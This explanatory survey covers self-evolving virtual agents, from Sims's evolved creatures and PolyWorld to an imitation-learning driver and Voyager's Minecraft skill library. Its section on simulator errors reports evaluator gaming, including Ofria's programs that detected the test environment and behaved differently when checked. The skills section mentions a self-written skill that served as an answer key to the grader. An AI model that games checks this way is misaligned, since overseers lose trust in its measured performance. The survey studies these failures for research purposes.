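# Self-evolving virtual agents: how simulated agents extend their own abilities, and what limits them

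## Evolved creatures: populations that change by mutation and recombination

In 1994 Karl Sims, a computer graphics researcher at Thinking Machines Corporation, bred simulated animals that swam, crawled and jumped, without designing their bodies or nervous systems. He wrote a genetic algorithm, a program that repeatedly scores a population of candidates, keeps the best, and replaces the rest with altered copies of the survivors. Virtual agents, meaning programs that perceive a simulated or software environment and act in it to reach goals, can gain abilities that nobody programmed in several ways. A genetic algorithm requires the least of them, because they do not have to plan or even learn.

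### One graph for body and controller

Each creature grew from a genotype, the description that offspring inherit. Sims's genotypes were graphs of nodes joined by one-way connections. Each node specified a rigid block's dimensions, the type and limits of the joint to its parent block, and how many times the block could repeat. Each connection specified the position, angle and scale at which the next block attached, and whether that block was mirrored. To build a body, the program started at a root node and followed the connections. Two connections to the same node produced a pair of limbs, and a node connected to itself produced a chain of segments.

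The same graph also contains the controller. Each node has a small circuit of sensors (for joint angle, contact or the direction of a light), neurons, and effectors that exert force at a joint. Because the circuit belongs to the node, every copy of a limb has its own copy of the circuit.

For each run, Sims picked one fitness measure: swimming speed, speed over land, jump height, or speed towards a light. A typical population had 300 creatures. The program simulated each for about ten seconds, kept the best fifth, discarded the rest, and gave the higher-scoring survivors more offspring. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a much later program that rewrites its own code, instead keeps an archive of old versions. About 40% of offspring had a single parent and differed from it only by mutation, which could change a number, redirect a connection, or add a node. The other 60% had two parents. Crossover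 produced half of these offspring, and grafting produced the other half.

An invented example shows how crossover and grafting work. Parent A has two nodes. Node 1 is a trunk with two connections to node 2, one of them mirrored, and node 2 is a paddle, so A grows into a three-block body with a paddle on each side of the trunk. Parent B has a trunk with one connection to its node 2, a segment that connects to itself to form a chain of four. B grows into a five-block water snake. For a crossover, the program lines up the nodes of both parents, copies from A, and switches to copying from B at a random point. If the switch falls after node 1, the child gets A's trunk and B's segment. The trunk's two connections still point to node 2, which is now B's repeating segment, so the child grows a four-block tail on each side and has nine blocks in all. Every tail block has its own copy of B's bending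 circuit. For a graft, the program copies the whole of A and redirects one of its connections to a node of B. That child could have a paddle on the left and a four-block tail on the right. Many children of either kind will swim worse than both parents, and the program removes them after the next round of scoring.

After 50 to 100 generations, Sims's simulations had produced paddlers, tail-waggers, water snakes, inchworm-like crawlers, and a creature that rocked itself forward by waving an appendage in the air. Some creatures that followed light had evolved fins for steering. The creatures within a run often converged on one design, and Sims got much of his variety by starting new runs from random populations.

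### Worlds without a score

Sims chose the score that determined which of his creatures bred. Larry Yaeger, then at Apple, largely did without such a score in a program from the same period. *Computational Genetics, Physiology, Metabolism, Neural Systems, Learning, Vision, and Behavior or PolyWorld* describes agents that live on a flat plain, where food grows and dead agents become food. Each agent sees a strip of coloured pixels, which its neural network uses to control seven behaviours, including eating, mating, fighting and moving. Every action uses energy, and so does every neuron. When two agents overlap and both activate their mating neuron, they produce a child whose genome is made from theirs by crossover and mutation.

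The genome holds a plan of the wiring. The strengths of the connections start out random and change during life by a Hebbian rule, one that depends on whether two neurons are active together:

$$s_{ij} \leftarrow s_{ij} + \eta\,(a_i - 0.5)(a_j - 0.5)$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the strength of the connection from neuron $j$ to neuron $i$, $a_i$ and $a_j$ are their activations between 0 and 1, and $\eta$ is a learning rate set by the genome. The connection strengthens when both activations are above 0.5 or both are below it, and weakens otherwise. Children do not inherit these learned changes.

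PolyWorld sometimes used an outside score to get a population started. Random first agents often die out, so Yaeger let the program restock the world with offspring of the fittest agents, as judged by a makeshift score that rewarded eating, mating, moving and long life. Once a population kept up its own numbers, the restocking stopped and only survival counted. Some runs never needed the score, and in others the population never became self-sustaining.

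The successful populations were often unimpressive. One consisted of "frenetic joggers", which ran straight ahead at full speed, always ready to eat and mate. This worked because their world happened to be benign enough. Other populations circled the edge of the world, where food and mates collected. Only agents in the latest simulation sought out food and circled it, or followed one another.

A group at Harvard's Kempner Institute, led by Aaron Walsman, has since run ecologies of this kind on a much larger scale and with no score at any stage. *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues, 2025) describes grid worlds of 64 × 64 to 1,024 × 1,024 cells, with six kinds of terrain and populations that passed 60,000. Each agent has a memoryless neural network with roughly 10,000 to 25,000 parameters. An agent with enough water,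 energy and biomass (the material of bodies) can reproduce alone, and its child gets its weights with a little random noise added to each. There is no crossover and no learning within a lifetime, so agents change only through mutation, as Walsman explains in an interview with John (2026), *What Happens When AI Isn’t Trained, But Evolves?*.

The main experiment took place on a simulated beach. Agents without a compass that wander inland die of thirst, and their biomass stays where they fall. In one run, this drained the sea of biomass until the last agent died at about step 185,000. Agents with a compass also died inland at first, but by about step 150,000 some lineages were walking inland, eating the biomass left there and returning to the water. Bejjani and colleagues call this mining, and count it as present when the free biomass on land drops at least 10% from its peak. They ran four trials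 of up to two million steps in each condition.

| World | Starting agents | Mining, with compass | Extinct, with compass | Mining, no compass | Extinct, no compass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 × 1,024 | 32,768 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| 512 × 512 | 8,192 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 256 × 256 | 2,048 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 128 × 128 | 512 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
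| 64 × 64 | 128 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

Four trials per cell is a small sample, but the researchers also ran 192 trials at two world sizes. Populations in the 128 × 128 worlds died out at about 25 times the rate of those in the 512 × 512 worlds. To test whether a large world behaves like many small ones side by side, with the bad luck averaging out, they held the total area and number of starting agents constant and divided them into 4, 16 or 64 separate worlds. With compasses, mining appeared in all 4 large worlds and in 15 of the 16 medium ones, while many of the 64 small populations collapsed. The number of founders made no visible difference. In a 256 × 256 world, 128 founders and 8,192 founders led to similar populations within 50,000 steps. Populations died out when the mutation noise was a tenth of the usual level or ten times that level.

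Bejjani and colleagues suggest that more variety survives in a bigger world because it holds more mutants at once and a locally successful mutant takes longer to spread across it.

In an all-ocean world, the group compared agents that could see the surrounding 7 × 7 cells with blind ones. In the largest world, sighted populations averaged about 63,000 agents and blind populations about 23,000. Sighted agents moved less and ate more. They also attacked less often, but killed about 0.73 agents per attack, compared with 0.24 for blind agents. The evidence for skilled predation is weaker than for skilled foraging, since blind agents had the higher kill rate in the small worlds, possibly because they crowd together.

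### The lineage improves

| | Sims's creatures | PolyWorld | Kempner grid worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Body and controller | Wiring plan, body traits, mutation rate | Network weights, body colour |
| What recombines | Nodes from two parents' graphs | Stretches of two parents' genomes | Nothing: each child has one parent |
| Who sets the tasks | Sims | Nobody directly; the world's food and energy rules | Nobody directly; the world's resource rules |
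| Who judges | An automatic fitness measure | Survival and births, after a start-up phase with a score | Survival and births |
| What stays fixed | Physics, joint types, neuron functions | Types of sense, seven behaviours, learning rule | Senses, actions, network size, mutation rate |

No creature in any of these worlds tries to improve itself. A grid-world agent's weights stay the same from birth to death, and agents can mine only because those whose weights happened to be slightly better left more offspring. These agents are reactive, meaning that they respond to what they sense and do not plan. PolyWorld's agents do learn during their lives, but their offspring do not inherit what they learn.

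PolyWorld comes closest to letting a lineage change how it evolves, because the mutation rate and the number of crossover points are themselves genes. Yaeger typically kept the rate between 0.01 and 0.1 and the number of crossover points between 2 and 8. The Kempner lineages are limited to the sensors that the researchers provide, so they can evolve a way to use a compass but cannot evolve the compass itself.

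### Errors in the simulator

Selection favors whatever raises the score, including behavior that exploits mistakes in the simulated physics. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 first-hand accounts of such surprises, including Sims's. When Sims first selected for speed over land, he got tall, rigid creatures that fell over, some with a somersault. He had scored creatures on their average speed over ten seconds, and falling gave them a high speed. He fixed this by letting each creature settle before scoring began.

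Evolved creatures have exploited faults in the simulator as well as in the measure used to select them. Sims's first method of computing motion built up errors when parts moved quickly, and swimmers that twitched small body parts gained energy from those errors and moved through the water at high speed. Some jumpers knocked two of their own corners together, which triggered a collision bug that threw them into the air. In later work by Cheney and colleagues, soft-bodied robots evolved bodies of only a few cells. The simulator used coarser time steps for smaller bodies, so the robots sank into the floor between steps, and the correcting force pushed them along.

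Each of these is a case of gaming the evaluator, which means raising the score without increasing what it was meant to measure. The problem also arises in simulations without a score. In early versions of PolyWorld, parents did not lose the energy their offspring received, and colonies of "indolent cannibals" spread, whose members stayed in one place, mated, and killed and ate each other. After Yaeger corrected this error, the behaviour appeared only occasionally.

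Charles Ofria's experiment is the most troubling in the collection for anyone who hopes to check each change before accepting it. Ofria wanted to stop self-copying programs from evolving faster replication. His system paused at every mutation, measured the mutant in a separate test environment, and eliminated it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Replication rates held steady for a while and then rose, because the test environment always supplied the same inputs and the surviving programs stopped copying whenever those inputs appeared. When Ofria randomised the inputs, the programs that spread were ones that only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their replication, so a fraction of them passed the test. He finally succeeded by tracking replication along each lineage in the real environment.

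Lehman and colleagues chose their accounts from 90 submissions because they were surprising, so the collection can't be used to estimate how often such surprises happen. They think the most common kind in their field is probably a mismatch between what a researcher measures and what the researcher wants. In most of the accounts, somebody noticed the problem because the result looked absurd, so an exploit that looked like competent walking could have gone unnoticed.

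### Levelling off

Artificial evolution also tends to run out of new things. *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution* notes that Tierra and Avida, two worlds of self-copying programs, produced a rich variety at first and then petered out. *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (2019) concludes that artificial life models are less open-ended than biology, and that nobody understands the mechanism behind open-endedness well enough to engineer it. *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* (2025) also reports that most such systems plateau in complexity.

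PolyWorld gives the clearest view of how a plateau forms. Yaeger, Griffith and Sporns (2011), in *Passive and Driven Trends in the Evolution of Complexity*, measured the complexity of each agent's neural activity as

$$C(X) = H(X) - \sum_i H(x_i \mid X - x_i)$$

where $H(X)$ is the entropy, or unpredictability, of all the neurons together, and each term in the sum is the unpredictability left in one neuron once the activity of all the others is known. $C$ is zero if the neurons are independent. If they all do the same thing, it amounts to only one neuron's entropy. High values need neurons that differ and still coordinate.

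One experiment ran ten simulated worlds, each with a twin in which births and deaths came at the same moments but happened to randomly chosen agents. This removed natural selection from the twins while keeping their population figures identical. For about 4,000 time steps, complexity rose faster with selection than without. It then levelled off, and by step 7,000 complexity was higher in the random twins. Seven of the ten worlds with selection stayed near this plateau until the end, at step 30,000, while complexity in the other three rose again after step 20,000. The proposed explanation for the plateau is that evolution had found a good enough solution and most departures from it did harm.

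When Yaeger and colleagues used complexity itself as the fitness score, it reached about 0.9, roughly three times the level under natural selection. The genome therefore allowed more complexity than natural selection had produced, but the agents had no use for it in their world. The agents that reached 0.9 spun in circles, so selecting directly for complexity was another case in which agents scored well without behaving usefully.

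This suggests a remedy: keep changing what the world demands. POET, a program that evolves obstacle courses together with the walkers that cross them, does so. The first version described its courses in a fixed format, and *Augmentative Topology Agents For Open-Ended Learning* (2022) points out that this limited how many distinct courses it could make. *Enhanced POET* (2020) draws its landscapes with a small network instead, and proposes a test for levelling off: count the new environments that the system both creates and eventually solves. While the count climbs, novelty has not stopped. The count can show that challenges are still new, but not that the walkers are becoming more complex. (SIMA 2, a game-playing agent, takes the idea further, with worlds that another model generates.)

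The Kempner results support the narrower claim that large worlds make a behaviour appear more dependably and last longer. In the beach run that Bejjani and colleagues describe in detail, the population stayed largely stable once mining was established, which is closer to a plateau than to endless invention. John reports that Walsman does not know whether evolving something as capable as an octopus would take a huge world or only a well-designed small one.

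The best evidence that a limit on complexity can be raised comes from Geb, a two-dimensional world of interacting agents with evolved neural controllers. In *Maximum Individual Complexity is Indefinitely Scalable in Geb*, Channon measured an individual's complexity as the number of different genes active in its neural development. He varied the world's side length, which limits the population, from 10 to 80 cells and the neuron limit from 20 to 160, with 20 runs for each combination. Complexity plateaued when he raised only one of these limits, but when he raised both it kept growing as far as he tested, over billions of reproductions per run.

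Complexity grew logarithmically with the maximum population or the maximum number of neurons, whichever was lower. Raising that lower limit from 80 to 160 therefore adds no more complexity than raising it from 40 to 80, and any computer of fixed size still limits complexity.

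## The virtual driver of 2005: a character that learns a model for its own decisions

Sims's creatures improved over generations but did not learn during their lives. In *Autonomous Virtual Agents Learning a Cognitive Model and Evolving* (2005), Toni Conde and Daniel Thalmann tried to make a single character that improves by learning. They worked on virtual humans for animation and games at the Virtual Reality Lab of EPFL, a Swiss technical university in Lausanne. Programmers in that field usually had to write out how each character decides. The EPFL character, which drives a car around a virtual city, instead copies decisions from stored examples and deletes old or redundant examples.

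### Reacting and planning

Conde and Thalmann distinguish two kinds of model that can control a character. A behavioural model reacts to the current situation, for example by braking at a red light. A cognitive model reasons and plans towards a distant goal, for example by choosing a lane for a turn two streets ahead. Funge, Tu and Terzopoulos had introduced cognitive models to animation in *Cognitive Modeling*. Their models covered what a character knows, how it acquires that knowledge, and how it uses it to plan.

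Such planners usually rely on tree search. The program simulates every action open to the character, then every action that could follow each of those, and so on, and picks the sequence with the best outcome. With $b$ actions at each step and $d$ steps, there are $b^d$ sequences. A driver with five options who decides 15 times a second has $5^{15}$, or about 30 billion, possible sequences for the next second. Conde's doctoral thesis, *Méthodes infographiques pour l'apprentissage des agents autonomes virtuels* (2005), which covers the same driver, explains that real-time planners are therefore limited to few actions and short plans. A city scene also has to run many characters at once.

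Dinerstein, Egbert and Ventura, in *Learning Policies for Embodied Virtual Agents Through Demonstration*, timed both tree search and lookup among stored examples in a similar system, which steered a spaceship through asteroids. A*, a tree search that tries the most promising branches first, took 0.2 seconds per decision and needed 104 seconds of computing for a flight that lasted 35 seconds on screen. Looking up a decision took 13 microseconds.

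### Looking up a decision

The EPFL method replaces the search with this kind of lookup. A person controls the character while the program records pairs of states (what the character senses) and actions (what the person chose to do). When the character later acts alone, the program finds the stored states most like the current one and copies what the person did there. Conde and Thalmann point out in *Learnable Behavioural Model for Autonomous Virtual Agents* that replaying the person's route would not work, because the traffic differs each time. SIMA 2 also learns from human play, on a far larger scale.

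The matching method is called k-nearest neighbours. In its simplest form, for actions such as pedal pressures that can take any value, it returns the average action of the $k$ closest cases:

$$a(s) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \in N_k(s)} a_i$$

Here $s$ is the current state, $N_k(s)$ is the set of the $k$ stored states nearest to it, and $a_i$ is the action stored with state $i$. Conde found that $k = 3$ worked well, keeping the answer local while still giving smooth movement. Conde also rescaled the inputs to reduce the average error.

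Here is an invented example with only two inputs. A car is moving at 9 m/s and is 18 m from a roundabout sign. To make the inputs comparable, the program divides speeds by 10 and distances by 20, so this state becomes (0.90, 0.90). The library holds five cases:

| Case | Speed (m/s) | Distance to sign (m) | Accelerator | Brake | Gap from current state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 19 | 0% | 100% | 0.05 |
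| B | 8 | 18 | 0% | 80% | 0.10 |
| C | 10 | 16 | 0% | 90% | 0.14 |
| D | 5 | 18 | 100% | 0% | 0.40 |
| E | 10 | 10 | 0% | 100% | 0.41 |

The gap is the straight-line distance between the rescaled states. For case C, it is $\sqrt{0.1^2 + 0.1^2} \approx 0.14$. The three nearest cases are A, B and C, so the program brakes at $(100 + 80 + 90)/3 = 90\%$ and does not press the accelerator. It does not simulate what might happen next.

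Averaging goes wrong when the demonstrations conflict. If a person steered left around an obstacle once and right around it another time, averaging the two actions steers the character straight into it. To remove such conflicts, Dinerstein and colleagues compared each recorded action with the median action of its five nearest neighbours, and deleted the case if the two differed by more than about 10% of the possible range. For the spaceship, a person recorded 6,000 pairs in eight minutes, and removing the conflicts took 16 seconds.

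They call the result a reactive policy. The EPFL driver is also reactive when it uses nearest neighbours, although Conde and Thalmann call what it learns a cognitive model. If the examples come from someone who planned ahead, the driver can behave as though it plans, but only in situations similar to those that person faced.

### Several models in one driver

A set of examples serves only one goal at a time, so Conde and Thalmann give the agent a separate learned model for each context. In this design, which they call the Learning Unit Architecture, the agent's internal state determines which model it uses. A driver might have one model for cruising and another for parking. The switching rule is the least clear part of the design because they do not explain how the internal state selects a model.

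The states within a model can also be divided among several learning methods. Conde and Thalmann used four:

- k-nearest neighbours keeps the examples themselves.
- Learning vector quantization replaces groups of examples with a few typical ones, called prototypes. When an example $X$ arrives, the nearest prototype $m$ moves towards it if the two belong to the same class and away from it otherwise, so that $m \leftarrow m \pm \alpha(X - m)$, where $\alpha$ is a small step size.
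- Decision surface mapping is a related prototype method.
- A support vector machine fits one function to all the examples and keeps only those that it needs to define the function.

Each method can use different inputs, which keeps their number small in each region. When the car moves from one region to the next, the program briefly blends the two methods' outputs to avoid a jerk. If the first method's output is 30% braking and the second's is 90%, an even blend gives 60%. Conde and Thalmann also used a support vector machine to decide which inputs should count most near a given state. Close to a stop line, for instance, an extra metre can matter more than a few degrees of heading.

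Finally, when the agent adds a new case, it tends to delete cases that are very old or very similar to the new one. Conde and Thalmann use "evolving" to mean this turnover of cases within a single agent, without a population or offspring. The turnover lets the agent keep up with changes in a person's behaviour. According to Conde, the agent can also fill gaps in its library from its own experience during use, so the programmer need not prepare it for every situation.

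Forgetting can also do harm. Conde notes that the agent can make mistakes if the animator waits too long before repeating a behaviour. Emergency stops are rare, so examples of them are likely to be old, but the driver may need them as much as newer ones. The design has no gate, meaning a step that accepts or rejects a change after checking its effect, so the agent deletes a case without testing whether it drives worse without it.

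### The drive through the city

The virtual city had traffic lights, road signs, pedestrians and other cars. The driver's model took in the car's position, orientation and distance from the nearest signal, and it controlled the accelerator and the steering wheel. A virtual co-pilot, which had learned the road signs, had its own controls. In one scene, the pilot wants to turn left, and the co-pilot displays an arrow to the right because the signs require a right turn.

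Conde and Thalmann report good driving, with the best results after 40 iterations. They do not define an iteration, and nearest-neighbour matching does not need any, because it only stores cases. Their measurements are of computing cost on a 3 GHz PC:

| Learner | Execution time | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| k-nearest neighbours | 15 microseconds | 1.4 MB |
| Decision surface mapping | 9 microseconds | 1.4 MB |
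| Learning vector quantization | 8 microseconds | 1.2 MB |
| Support vector machine | 6 microseconds | 24 KB |

At 15 frames per second, a program has about 67 milliseconds per frame, enough for more than 4,000 nearest-neighbour decisions. This supports the claim that the method is fast enough for games. The support vector machine used nearly 60 times less memory than nearest neighbours, while the two prototype methods saved little or none. (The thesis gives slightly lower storage for the prototype methods, 1.3 and 1.0 MB.)

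The paper has no comparable figures for the driving. Conde and Thalmann did not report how often the car crashed or ran a red light, and did not score it against a hand-written driver. They did not compare versions with and without forgetting, or with one learning unit and several, so the results don't show whether either idea helped.

In the thesis, Conde makes a rough comparison of three drivers, rating them mostly with plus and minus signs. The first used a hand-programmed cognitive model and drove poorly, because it could not plan far enough ahead and its choice of actions was too coarse. The second used nearest neighbours with simplified vision, and the third added a fuller set of virtual senses. Conde judged both learned versions better than the first. The drivers averaged 20, 10 and 15 m/s respectively, but speed is a poor measure of driving quality here, since the first driver was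 fastest partly because it did not slow down at intersections.

The best numerical evidence of imitation comes from a different learner in the same city. In *Learnable Behavioural Model*, Conde and Thalmann used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward a demonstrator seems to be pursuing. The method assumes that this reward is a weighted sum of known driving features. Three minutes of demonstration gave 2,700 samples. After 40 iterations, the learner's average feature values were 0.059 for the accelerator and 0.266 for the wheel, against 0.060 and 0.290 for the demonstrator. These figures show that the learner drove like the demonstrator, but it could have matched a careless driver just as closely. Conde and Thalmann chose the final policy by inspection.

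### How much the agent does by itself

In Conde and Thalmann's method, an agent learns a cognitive model while a human animator controls its actions and decisions. This removes the work of writing rules, but somebody still has to demonstrate the behaviour. Conde and Thalmann describe the agent as learning "by itself", a phrase that better fits an earlier system by Dinerstein, Egbert and colleagues (2004), described in *Fast and learnable behavioral and cognitive modeling for virtual character animation*, whose characters could learn by trial and error from a reward.

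| Question | The virtual driver |
|---|---|
| What changes | The stored cases and the models fitted to them |
| What recombines | The actions of neighbouring cases, by averaging, and the outputs of several learners, by blending |
| Who sets the tasks | Conde and Thalmann |
| Who judges | Conde and Thalmann, mostly by watching |
| What stays fixed | The senses, the inputs, the learning methods and the forgetting rule |

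People also built much of what the driver appears to understand. Its virtual senses come from an earlier framework for filtering and combining sight, hearing and touch, described in *An Artificial Life Environment for Autonomous Virtual Agents* (Conde and Thalmann, 2004). A designer labels each sign in the city model with its meaning, and the program looks up the label when the sign comes within range, because the driver cannot recognise a stop sign by its shape. Designers also marked the ends of the pedestrian crossings, and pedestrians with a destination follow precomputed shortest paths.

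Some of the example driving also came from scripts. Conde describes a car on a preset route that alternated between correct and incorrect driving to supply data for learning. In the correct approach to a roundabout, a script brakes the car from 10 to 5 m/s and then lets it speed up again. In the incorrect one, the car stays at 10 m/s, and Conde notes that the learner needs a penalty for such data. A driver that learns from these records to brake at roundabouts is reproducing a rule that a programmer had already written.

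Imitation also limits how far the driver can improve. Averaging can smooth out a demonstrator's small errors, but it cannot produce a manoeuvre that none of the examples contain. To handle a new task, the driver needs new demonstrations and perhaps new inputs. Five years later, *Cognitive and Behavioral Model Ensembles for Autonomous Virtual Characters* (Whiting, Dinerstein and colleagues, 2010) still described such models as too specific to reuse easily, and proposed combining existing ones.

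### A state space too large to test

Conde and Thalmann do not guarantee that their technique will work for every agent and virtual world. They add that it can be hard to get exactly the intended behaviour when an agent learns while in use.

In the thesis, Conde raises the deeper problem that both behavioural and cognitive models can act unexpectedly in some states, and nobody can test every state when the inputs vary continuously. This worries Conde in car and flight simulators used for training. A coarse check of two position coordinates, a distance and an orientation, at 100 values each, would cover 100 million combinations. At 15 per second, a simulator would need about 77 days to run through them once, without varying the pedestrians or the other cars.

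Nearest-neighbour matching does offer some protection because, as Dinerstein and colleagues note, its output always lies between the actions of the neighbouring cases. The car therefore never brakes harder than the hardest braking among them. But the program returns an answer even when the nearest cases are very different from the current situation. Suppose the car in the invented example is moving at 3 m/s, 5 m from the sign. The library has no similar case, and the three nearest are D, E and B. Their average is 33% accelerator and 60% brake, so the car presses both pedals at once, which nobody demonstrated.

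More examples would fill such gaps, but the number needed to cover the space grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Forgetting can also open new gaps, so the driver may fail a test that it passed before it deleted some of its cases.

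## Voyager: a Minecraft player that writes and reuses its own skills

The EPFL driver needed new demonstrations for each new task. Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, chooses its own tasks, writes a short program for each, and stores the programs that work so that later ones can call them. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) built Voyager around GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI that makes the agent's decisions. GPT-4 is a foundation model, which is a large model trained on broad data. The stored programs form a skill library, and many later agents have one too.

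Minecraft has no fixed goal. Players dig up materials and craft tools, and better tools give access to better materials, so a player progresses from wooden tools to stone, iron and finally diamond ones.

### From task to stored skill

Voyager's curriculum, the part that proposes tasks, is a prompt to GPT-4. The prompt contains the aim of discovering as many different things as possible, the player's inventory and surroundings, and lists of completed and failed tasks. GPT-4 replies with one short task, such as mining some iron ore. Wang and colleagues tell it to avoid tasks that are still too hard. They also rule out building tasks, because Voyager works from text and cannot see whether a wall is standing.

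Voyager uses a second prompt to have GPT-4 write a JavaScript program for the task. The program can use basic commands that Wang and colleagues wrote, such as `mineBlock` and `craftItem`, and skills from the library. Voyager runs the program and returns any error messages to GPT-4, along with game feedback, such as the need for seven more ingots to make an iron chestplate. It then uses a third prompt to have GPT-4 compare the task with the player's state, decide whether the program succeeded, and suggest a correction if it did not. After four failed attempts, Voyager moves on to another task, though the curriculum can propose the failed one again later.

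When the evaluator approves a program, Voyager stores it with a description written by GPT-3.5, a cheaper model. It indexes the description by its embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. For each new task, GPT-3.5 suggests how to do it, and Voyager retrieves the five skills whose embeddings best match that suggestion and the latest game messages. In 309 test retrievals, the right skill came first 80.2% of the time and was among the first five 96.5%.

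### How one skill uses another

The stored skill `smeltFiveRawIron` reuses an older skill, `craftFurnace`, which makes a furnace from cobblestone. Smelting needs a furnace, so the program first looks for one in the inventory and calls `craftFurnace` if there is none. It then checks the four neighbouring positions for an empty one, places the furnace there, and smelts five pieces of raw iron with coal as fuel. GPT-4 did not have to work out again how to make a furnace, and a later program for iron tools can call the smelting skill in a single line.

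Wang and colleagues instruct GPT-4 to write general functions and to check for every item needed, but this example program always smelts five pieces and never checks for coal or raw iron. It also depends on `craftFurnace`, so a fault in that skill would break both.

### Results in Minecraft

Wang and colleagues compared Voyager with three earlier agents, which they had to adapt to Minecraft. ReAct alternates written reasoning with actions, Reflexion adds written reflection on mistakes, and AutoGPT splits a goal into subgoals. Each agent had three runs of up to 160 rounds of prompting. Voyager found 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as the best of the others. (The journal version of *Voyager*, Wang (2024), gives the ratio as 3.1.) AutoGPT found 11, 22 and 25 items in its three runs, and neither ReAct nor Reflexion found more than five in any run. Voyager also travelled 2.3 times as far.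 The next table gives the average number of rounds each agent took to reach each level of tools, with the number of successful runs in brackets.

| Agent | Wooden | Stone | Iron | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | never | never | never | never |
| Reflexion | never | never | never | never |
| AutoGPT | 92 (3 of 3) | 94 (3 of 3) | 135 (3 of 3) | never |
| Voyager without its library | 7 (3 of 3) | 9 (3 of 3) | 29 (3 of 3) | never |
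| Voyager | 6 (3 of 3) | 11 (3 of 3) | 21 (3 of 3) | 102 (1 of 3) |

Voyager reached wooden tools 15.3 times as fast as AutoGPT, but it was almost as fast without its library. The library seems to have mattered more for harder tools. Voyager reached iron tools in 21 rounds with it and 29 without it, and reached diamond tools only with it. But the round counts are averages over three runs that varied widely, and only one run reached diamond tools.

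A separate test gives better evidence that the library helps. Wang and colleagues emptied the player's inventory, put it in a new Minecraft world, and gave it four unfamiliar tasks, such as making a compass. Voyager completed all four in every attempt, taking 18 to 21 rounds on average. Without the library, it took 26 to 36 rounds and failed one attempt to make a diamond pickaxe. AutoGPT completed none of the tasks on its own, but succeeded in four of twelve attempts when it could use Voyager's library.

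The other ablations, tests that remove or replace one part, had larger effects. When Voyager drew its tasks at random from a list of 101 items, it found 93% fewer items, because many tasks came before the player had the tools for them. Removing the self-check reduced the number of items found by 73%. Without the library, Voyager found items as quickly as the full version at first, but then tended to level off.

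### What GPT-4 already knew

GPT-4's weights never change while Voyager plays. Everything the agent learns is in its library and its task lists. (SIMA 2, by contrast, trains its weights on its own experience.)

GPT-4 also had extensive prior knowledge of Minecraft. Wang and colleagues made a Minecraft wiki optional because even GPT-3.5 had good knowledge of the game's rules, and their prompts add hints, such as that iron ore is usually underground. This knowledge had gaps. The curriculum sometimes proposed making a copper sword, which did not exist in the game, and programs tried to burn cobblestone as fuel. Wang and colleagues did not test Voyager in a game unfamiliar to GPT-4, so we cannot tell from their results how much of Voyager's progress came from discovery rather than prior knowledge. Voyager collected 5.7 times as many items when GPT-4 wrote the code as when GPT-3.5 did, so the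 results depend heavily on the underlying model.

| Question | Voyager |
|---|---|
| What changes | The skill library and the lists of completed and failed tasks |
| What recombines | Stored programs, which new programs call |
| Who sets the tasks | GPT-4, within rules that Wang and colleagues wrote |
| Who judges | GPT-4, under a separate prompt |
| What stays fixed | The model's weights, the prompts and the basic commands |

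### Tests of self-written skills

Many newer agents store a skill as a folder with written instructions and sometimes scripts. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured whether such skills help on 87 tasks from fields such as finance, science and software engineering, graded pass or fail by automatic tests. Across 18 combinations of model and harness (the prompts, tools and control code around a model), human-written skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%.

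For three of those combinations, Li and colleagues also tested skills that the agent wrote itself. One session of the agent read the task and wrote skills for it, but was instructed not to solve it. A second session then tried the task with only those skills. Voyager, by contrast, stores a program only after it has worked.

In *Skill∞*, Tao, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran 83 of the tasks with a newer model, GPT-6 Luna, and added a condition closer to Voyager's. In that condition, an agent drafted a skill, studied failed attempts that used it, and revised it, testing up to four new versions. A separate reviewer could reject a version, for example if the agent never opened it. The table gives pass rates in per cent, with the GPT-6 Luna figures from Tao and colleagues and the rest from Li and colleagues.

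| Model and harness | No skills | Self-written in one pass | Self-written and revised | Human-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7, Claude Code | 43.0 | 34.9 | not tested | 61.2 |
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 46.8 | 35.5 | not tested | 66.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini CLI | 36.0 | 24.5 | not tested | 60.8 |
| GPT-6 Luna, Codex | 45.5 | 42.9 | 60.7 | 56.4 |

Skills written in one pass did not help in any of these tests, but the size of the harm is in dispute. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, cites an earlier SkillsBench result in which agents with such skills scored only 1.3 points lower than agents without skills. The larger losses in the current version don't cleanly measure the skills' quality either. Li and colleagues examined 12 runs with large differences between conditions and found that in 10 of them the agent never opened the generated skills. In other cases, writing the skills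 used up effort that the task needed, or a skill contained a mistake stated with confidence. One skill called for an unnecessary unit conversion, which made the computed mass wrong by a factor of 1,000. The benchmark's maintainers later changed that test to also accept this reading of the units. The clearest success was a skill that worked as an answer key because it listed the exact elements the test would check.

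Revision seems to make the difference. In *SkillAxe* (Gautam, Radhakrishna and Gulwani, 2026), models diagnosed and rewrote their own skills without any test results, which closed 47–67% of the gap to human-written skills. Tao and colleagues used test results, and their skills outperformed the human-written ones overall, though not in cybersecurity, science or finance. They wrote a separate skill for each SkillsBench task, so their pass rates are weak evidence of whether a skill learned on one task helps with another. Their method also needs tasks that a program can score reliably.

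### How a library goes wrong

Voyager's gate is a single judgement by GPT-4. Wang and colleagues report that it once failed to accept spider string as proof that the player had beaten a spider. That kind of error only loses a good skill, while the opposite error stores a bad one that later programs may call. *SkillOps* (2026) points out that an agent can repair a failure during one task and leave the faulty skill in the library, where it causes another failure the next time. (A stored skill can also be harmful even though it works, which is a problem of safety.)

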